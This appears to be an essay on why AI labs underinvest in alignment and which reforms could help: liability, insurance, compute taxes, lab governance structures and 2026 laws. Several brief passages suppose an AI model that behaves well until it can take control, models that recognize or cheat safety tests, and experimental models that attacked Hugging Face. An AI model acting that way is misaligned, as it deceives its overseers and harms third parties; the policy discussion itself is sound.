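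Alignment spending looks more like the carbon case than the charity case. People have little intuition for the difference between cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and cutting it by one point, although the second is worth ten times as much. Investors might therefore reward a modest safety program almost as well as one that prevents far more harm. If they pay a fixed amount for a lab that seems responsible, the lab will do only enough safety work to seem responsible.

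Both experiments tested what people pay when they buy, but Hart and Zingales expect more from voting. *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* (2021), by Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets, studies a real vote at a Dutch pension fund. The fund asked its members whether it should do more to press companies on social and environmental goals. About two-thirds voted yes, many of them even though they expected lower returns as a result.

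This is the best evidence here for Hart and Zingales's view. The members were bound by the result, and each was deciding for the whole fund rather than about one small purchase. But the fund did not ask them how much they would give up, so the vote doesn't show whether they would pay more to prevent a greater harm. Pension savers who answer a questionnaire may also be kinder than the average investor in a frontier lab.

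The evidence supports a limited version of the theory. Many investors have aims beyond money and would probably vote for some alignment work that doesn't pay for itself. But their concern can't be counted on to grow with the size of the harm, which is the main reason to spend so much on preventing an AI catastrophe.

### Why share prices reveal little about extinction

Another approach is to look at market prices instead of what investors say. Investors who thought that AI might kill everyone couldn't protect themselves by selling their shares in the labs building it.

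Suppose an investor has $10,000 and expects that, if humanity survives the next year, a lab's shares will return 12% and a government bond 4%. The investor also believes there is a 10% chance of extinction, which would make both worthless. This reduces the expected value of the shares from $11,200 to $10,080 and that of the bond from $10,400 to $9,360, but the shares are still the better choice. The risk of extinction gives people a reason to save less and spend more now, but not to hold one asset instead of another.

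If a smaller disaster would bankrupt the lab but leave the bond untouched, investors should pay less for the lab's shares. Studies of share prices after incidents can therefore provide some evidence about ordinary failures.

The level of the whole stock market is also ambiguous. A simple formula for the price of a share is

P = D/(k + δ − g)

Here D is next year's dividend, k is the return that investors would require if there were no risk of extinction, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the yearly growth rate of dividends if everyone survives. With k at 10%, g at 5% and δ at zero, the share is worth 20 times its dividend. Raising δ to 1% lowers that to about 17 times. But if AI also raises g by one percentage point, the price returns to 20 times the dividend, and someone who saw only the price would conclude that nothing had changed.

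High prices for AI shares might reflect fear. In *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025), the economist Andrew Chen shows that people who think AI could ruin them may buy AI stocks as insurance, because the shares should rise if AI takes their jobs. They would pay a high price for this protection without thinking that AI is safe. The insurance works only in disasters that leave the owners alive and their property rights intact.

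### Whether interest rates are a better gauge

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish look at interest rates instead, because the fear of extinction affects whether people save at all. Their argument, first published in 2023 and set out in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, starts from a standard formula for the interest rate after inflation:

r = ρ + σg + δ

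In this formula, ρ is people's impatience and g is the expected growth of their consumption. σ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and δ is again the yearly chance of extinction. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer or expect to die, so lenders demand a higher interest rate in both cases.

With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth at 1%, the real interest rate is 2%. It rises to 11% if people expect AI to raise growth to 10% a year, and to 7% if they instead expect a 5% yearly chance of extinction and no extra growth. Chow and his co-authors observed that real interest rates on 30-year American government bonds were below 2% in early 2023, and concluded that markets expected neither a great AI boom nor an AI catastrophe in the coming decades.

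The evidence for the formula is that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. No comparable history exists for extinction, so the claim that expecting it also raises rates relies on theory. Because a rise in rates could mean that people expect either faster growth or extinction, it is of limited use to someone deciding how much to spend on alignment.

Critics also doubt that traders who expected extinction would push rates up. A bet on higher rates pays only if other traders become frightened and rates rise early enough for the trader to spend the winnings before extinction. Otherwise, the trader's only gain is from borrowing to spend more in the meantime, and few people can borrow enough to affect the price of government bonds. Fear of AI might even push rates down, because people who expect to lose their jobs to machines have a good reason to save more beforehand.

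In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average after the releases and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if each release had made investors expect much faster growth or a greater danger of extinction.

In the paper's model, this means that investors came to expect slower consumption growth, or thought extreme outcomes of either kind less likely. That would be reassuring if the investors had understood the releases well. But the study covers only two years of releases, and other news also moves bond yields over several weeks. Investors may also have expected a better AI model and been disappointed.

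Even a perfect measure of extinction risk wouldn't show whether investors want more alignment spending. Suppose we knew from interest rates that bondholders expected a 1% chance of extinction each year. A lab that halved that risk would benefit everyone, but its own shareholders would receive only a small part of the gain. Its share price could rise or fall slightly, depending on what the work cost, and we couldn't learn which from the bond market.

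## Which reforms each cause calls for

If an externality causes most of the underinvestment in alignment, it seems to follow that no horizon reform can fix it. Only making labs pay for the harm they do would work, and changes to executive pay or shareholder votes would be a distraction. Roe comes close to this view. He warns that politicians like horizon reforms partly because they need no unpopular tax. The argument has three premises:

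1. A horizon reform changes only how much weight a firm's decision-makers give to its later gains and losses.
2. The harm in an externality never becomes a loss to the firm.
3. The decision-makers care only about the firm's gains and losses.

If all three are true, the conclusion follows, since patience gives nobody a reason to avoid a cost that the firm will never pay.

### Where the premises fail

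Pay that vests slowly fits the premise that horizon reforms change only how much weight a firm gives the future, but founder control also affects whose interests count. A founder with most of the votes can ignore this quarter's share price, but can also ignore shareholders who object to spending money on other people's safety.

By definition, the harm from a pure externality never returns to the firm, but nobody can be sure beforehand which harms are pure externalities. Harm to strangers may hurt a lab later through a lawsuit, a new law or a loss of trust. In those cases a more patient lab has more reason to prevent the harm, although the cost to the lab comes from the court, the legislature or the public.

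The weakest premise is that decision-makers care only about the firm. Roe himself says that executives' consciences, like regulation, can stop a firm from passing its costs to others.

A reform that changes only time horizons can't give a purely profit-seeking firm a reason to prevent harm that will never cost it anything. Such a reform can still help outsiders as a side effect. In the earlier model, ending myopia raised one lab's spending from $0.4 billion to $1 billion, though society needed $100 billion.

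### How the main horizon reforms work

| Reform | What it changes | What can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Paying executives in shares they must hold for years | Lowers π, the weight they give to today's share price | They care about the price again as the holding period ends |
| Extra votes for long-term shareholders | Gives people who rarely sell more power over managers | Those shareholders may still judge managers by current profit |
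| Founder control | Lowers π by removing the threat of takeover or dismissal | Founders may want to sell shares themselves |
| Staying private | Removes the daily share price | Investors set a new price at each funding round |

None of these reforms changes the share of the harm that comes back to the firm. With the earlier numbers, lowering π from 0.2 to 0.05 means that a dollar of hidden spending has to bring investors only $1.32, instead of $2.50, to avoid being cut. Spending rises from $32 billion to $61 billion at the lab whose alignment work mostly benefits investors, and from $0.4 billion to $0.76 billion at the lab whose work mostly benefits outsiders.

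Evidence on delayed pay is mixed but fairly encouraging. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017) that companies' investment grew more slowly when their chief executives' shares were about to vest. That fits Stein's theory, so making executives wait years for shares that then vest all at once may only postpone the problem. Releasing the shares gradually, including after the executive has left, should work better.

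Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal (2017) compared companies whose shareholders narrowly approved proposals for long-term executive pay with companies whose shareholders narrowly rejected them. Approval raised the companies' value and led them to invest more in innovation and in relations with employees, customers and the public. Some of these people can quit or buy elsewhere, so a company that harms them also hurts itself to some degree. The study is weaker evidence of how long-term pay affects a company's treatment of strangers who can do neither.

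Under a 2014 French law, shares that an owner has registered for two years carry double votes by default, unless the company's shareholders opt out. Roe and colleagues found no strong evidence that any of the horizon reforms in EY's study for the European Commission works as intended.

### How patience can increase harm

A patient firm may put more money into a harmful activity because it values distant profits more. Suppose a lab could spend $10 billion on a more dangerous kind of model that would bring in $20 billion ten years later. If its investors require a return of 10% a year, that revenue is worth only $7.7 billion today, so they refuse. If a reform lowers the required return to 5%, the revenue is worth $12.3 billion today, and they agree. If the model also imposes an expected $15 billion of harm on outsiders, in today's money, the reform has made society worse off.

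Roe and colleagues make the same point about oil. In 2019, Shell reported an investment horizon of 10–20 years, and BP and Total publish 30-year energy forecasts. The companies' high payouts to shareholders may even result from foresight, if they expect demand for oil to fall and see less reason to drill. Roe and colleagues also mention a study that attributes the Mafia's long survival to its long-term outlook.

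Impatient investors sometimes help outsiders. Roe cites work by Pat Akey and Ian Appel, who found that emissions fell at companies targeted by activist hedge funds, partly because the funds improved management and cut back poorly run operations. In the two-firm race described earlier, patience made each firm more eager to release an untested product.

### When a longer horizon protects outsiders

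Suppose an early release would earn a lab an extra $30 million but do $200 million of harm to strangers. The lab expects a law that will make it pay $40 million of this in five years. At a discount rate of 10%, that payment is worth $25 million today, so the lab releases the model. At 5%, it is worth $31 million, so the lab waits. The longer horizon protects the public only because the lab expects the law, since without it the lab would release the model at either rate.

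The patient lab also has a stronger motive to stop the law from passing, because defeating it would be worth $31 million to that lab and $25 million to the impatient one. A horizon reform is therefore safest where the firm can't easily weaken the rules that will later apply to it.

Roe describes another case in which short horizons hurt outsiders. Executives who want to meet this quarter's profit target may put off fixing an environmental problem, then find it hard to fix it the next quarter, until delaying becomes a habit. A lab could similarly postpone a safety repair before a launch. If the repair would have paid for itself, reducing the short-term pressure helps both investors and the public.

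The other exception is when the people in control care about outsiders but investors would otherwise stop them from acting on that concern. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set up unusual structures that might let those people do so.

### Anthropic's trust and founder share

*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees include Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The seven co-founders control the election of the other three directors through a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote and no right to profits.

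Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders keep this vote even if they give away nearly all their ordinary shares. It lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the company that holds it for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

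The founder share lets the founders take a longer view, because investors can't remove them after a bad quarter. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that insulation from outside shareholders was part of the share's purpose. But the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock. If they plan to sell much of it soon to fund charities, they will still care about the price they get.

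The founder share affects aims because the people in control lose little of their own money by being generous. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so the seven own roughly a tenth of the company between them. They would bear about $25 million of the $250 million that investors lose on the fourth step of alignment spending. They would approve that step if they valued a dollar for other people at more than about 1.2 cents of their own money. After they give away 80% of their shares, the threshold falls to a quarter of a cent.

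This arithmetic applies to any aim the founders have. Someone who controls a lab but bears little of its losses can also race for scientific glory or political influence at little personal expense. Founder control replaces investors' aims with the founders', so outsiders gain only if the founders' aims are better.

The trust is a more direct attempt to change aims. Its trustees don't lose money when the directors they choose approve costly safety work. However, choosing directors is an imprecise way to influence a budget. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to decide whether Anthropic releases a dangerous model. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

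It is also unclear how firmly the trust could oppose the founders. Mowshowitz reads the share-offering papers as letting the founders and employees together overrule it, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust's own agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check all the conditions under which the trust could lose its power.

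### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

This power gives the foundation more explicit influence over aims than Anthropic's trust has. The foundation would bear only $65 million of the $250 million loss on the fourth step, and a charity that exists to benefit humanity should accept that. But many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two of the foundation's directors are more separate from the company.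 Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

The foundation's control also protects managers from impatient shareholders, but not from the need to raise money. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if the structure made it hard to go public at a good price. Gioino (2026) reports this view in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* and describes a paper by Fried and Idan Reiter on how guardians like the foundation can backfire.

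Fried and Reiter's first example is Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000 and let independent directors protect its social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the license of the brand's Israeli producer. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits and lost billions of dollars in market value. It then gave the producer permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent.

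Their second example is OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Fried concludes that the attempt probably harmed safety overall. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the firing, so the case is a poor test of whether a board would stop a dangerous model. But it does show that employees can still pressure a board insulated from shareholders by threatening to quit.

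Fried prefers Anthropic's design because a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, which should discourage the trustees from going too far. Someone worried about externalities should see that power as a weakness, since investors would be most likely to use it when safety was expensive for them. Fried said this before Anthropic published its plan for the founder share.

### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

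Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger was speaking for himself, and he judged the risk from current models to be low, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

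By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August and was just resuming after a second pause.

The two men's complaints are evidence that guardians with a public mission don't reliably satisfy even a lab's insiders. Coxon's complaint is more informative about causes because he objected to a race, which even patient and well-meaning leaders can feel forced to join. Hubinger shares Coxon's worry but stayed, which fits that reading. Robinson's complaint about culture could point to short-sighted managers, conflicting aims or simply bad management.

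Two departures are weak evidence, though. These companies have thousands of employees, and satisfied ones rarely publish their reasons for staying. Coxon also left before the founder share existed, so he did not witness how it works. Nobody can observe how much faster Anthropic or OpenAI would have moved as an ordinary company. The best evidence would be a documented case in which the trust or the foundation's committee forced a lab to accept a large cost that its executives opposed.

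### Liability for near misses

Internalizing reforms try to change what a lab pays rather than who runs it. Gabriel Weil makes the fullest case for using liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants strict liability, under which a lab pays for the harm its system causes even if the lab was not careless. Under the usual negligence rule, a victim must show that the lab failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when nobody knows what reasonable care is.

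Strict liability alone would not cover a catastrophe, because the lab could not pay and the courts might not survive. Weil therefore wants courts to add punitive damages for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose a lab runs a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $10 billion a year. If the same flaws cause five smaller accidents a year, adding $2 billion to the damages for each would make the lab pay the full expected cost in advance.

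A lab that is liable for small accidents could prevent those and leave the large danger in place. To address this, Weil proposes setting the highest damages for accidents whose prevention would also have done the most to prevent a catastrophe. This works only if the problems that could cause a catastrophe also cause smaller accidents first, which would not happen with a model that behaved perfectly until it could take control.

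The main objection is that courts can't estimate such risks. A jury would have little basis for choosing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, yet the choice would change the damages a hundredfold. Weil's side can reply that current law puts the figure at zero, which is probably a worse estimate. A harder obstacle is the US Supreme Court's view that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. For a $10 million accident, nine times the compensation is $90 million, less than a twentieth of what the example requires. Legislation might give courts a stronger basis for larger awards, but the constitutional limit would remain.

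### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require labs to insure against the harm they might do, which would partly solve the judgment-proof problem. In the earlier example, investors in a $50 billion lab gained only $500 million from a cut in risk that was worth $10 billion to society as a whole. If the lab had to buy full cover at a fair price, the same cut would lower its premium by $10 billion. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the lab's safety work and charge careless labs more.

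But insurers may be unable to provide that much cover, as Anthropic warned its investors. American nuclear law offers a partial model. Each plant must carry private insurance of about $500 million, and after a larger accident all plant owners contribute to a shared fund. A similar fund would give each lab a financial stake in the others' safety. Losses beyond the fund would still fall on the public, so insurance suits large accidents better than extinction.

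Insurers would also need to tell safe labs from unsafe ones. If they charged every lab the same, being careful wouldn't lower a lab's premium, and insurance would make labs less afraid of being sued.

### A tax on AI chips

Jones wants far more money for safety research than labs now spend, and suggests that a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, could provide it. He estimates that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). A chip tax alone would probably not raise that much, since a 20% tax on $500 billion of chip purchases would bring in at most $100 billion.

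The tax would also make computing more expensive and so slow AI down. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* objects that, by the usual standards of public finance, this is about as bad as a tax can be. Economists generally dislike taxes on business inputs because such taxes push firms into wasteful ways of producing. But those standards assume that computing harms nobody else. If some computing endangers other people, a moderate tax on it may prevent more harm than it causes.

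A better objection is that the tax treats careful and careless labs alike. It discourages a hospital's medical research and a lab's safety tests as much as a reckless training run. It therefore reduces the amount of AI without giving a lab any reason to make its AI safer. A discount for safety work could help if auditors could agree on what counts.

The effect of a compute tax also depends on what it covers. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* predicts that governments would tax tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that models process, and charge either data centers or users. A tax on users' tokens would miss experimental models still in the lab, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

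### Safety rules and public research

A government can also require a level of safety. Shavell compared such rules with liability in 1984. Rules have an advantage when a firm couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, while liability has an advantage when the firm knows much more about the risk than a regulator does. All of these conditions hold for frontier AI, which is a reason to use both.

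In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy finds that minimum standards for either AI providers or their business customers raise investment in safety. Strict standards also lower profits, which might slow the use of AI or drive a provider out of the market. But Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk. If a lab can't afford to prevent a catastrophe, the public may be better off when it closes, even though people lose a useful product.

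Critics often complain that safety rules go out of date before officials finish writing them. Rules that require outside testing and set a limit on risk should last longer than rules that prescribe a method, but they depend on tests that models can't recognize or cheat on.

Public funding suits research that every lab can copy. No single lab would fund the training method in the earlier example, but a government could pay for it because a government counts the benefit to all five labs. Jones argues for spending large sums by comparing AI with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to fight a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people, and many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as great.

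If a government funds alignment research, labs might cut their own, so total spending would rise by less than the government pays. The government could limit this by funding only work that labs don't do, or by requiring labs to match its money. It would also need to get the researchers it funds access to the strongest models, which only the labs have. And it can't make labs use the findings, or wait for them, just by funding the research.

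### What visible spending can do

If myopia is the cause, disclosing alignment spending could fix most of the problem, as long as investors can also judge what the money achieves. If an externality is the cause, disclosure does little to change what investors want, and some may ask the lab to spend less. But a regulator could still use the disclosure to write a standard, a victim's lawyer could use it to show that a lab had skipped a cheap precaution, and rival labs could use it to check whether everyone was keeping to an agreement. In both cases, a lab may start to spend on whatever the auditors count, so a disclosed budget is more reliable evidence when someone independent also tests the models.

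### The law in late 2026

Weil's full scheme remains a proposal, but lawmakers have adopted parts of the general idea. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies from defending lawsuits by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but victims still have to prove the rest of their case.

Another California law, SB 53, took effect on the same day. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. For a company that has just raised $81 billion, such a fine is too small to make it bear much of the harm it might cause. The reports may matter more, because they give regulators and victims information they would otherwise lack.

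The European Union has gone further on liability for defective products. A 2024 directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes producers of software, including AI systems, liable without fault if a defect kills or injures someone, damages private property or destroys personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money lost to an AI-assisted fraud. The European Commission dropped a separate proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The EU's AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which for a large lab is a much stronger incentive than California's $1 million.

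American courts have decided little about AI companies' liability. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce a verdict on how much a chatbot's maker owes. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is only weeks old, but if the state wins, labs could have to pay for some harm that third parties now bear.
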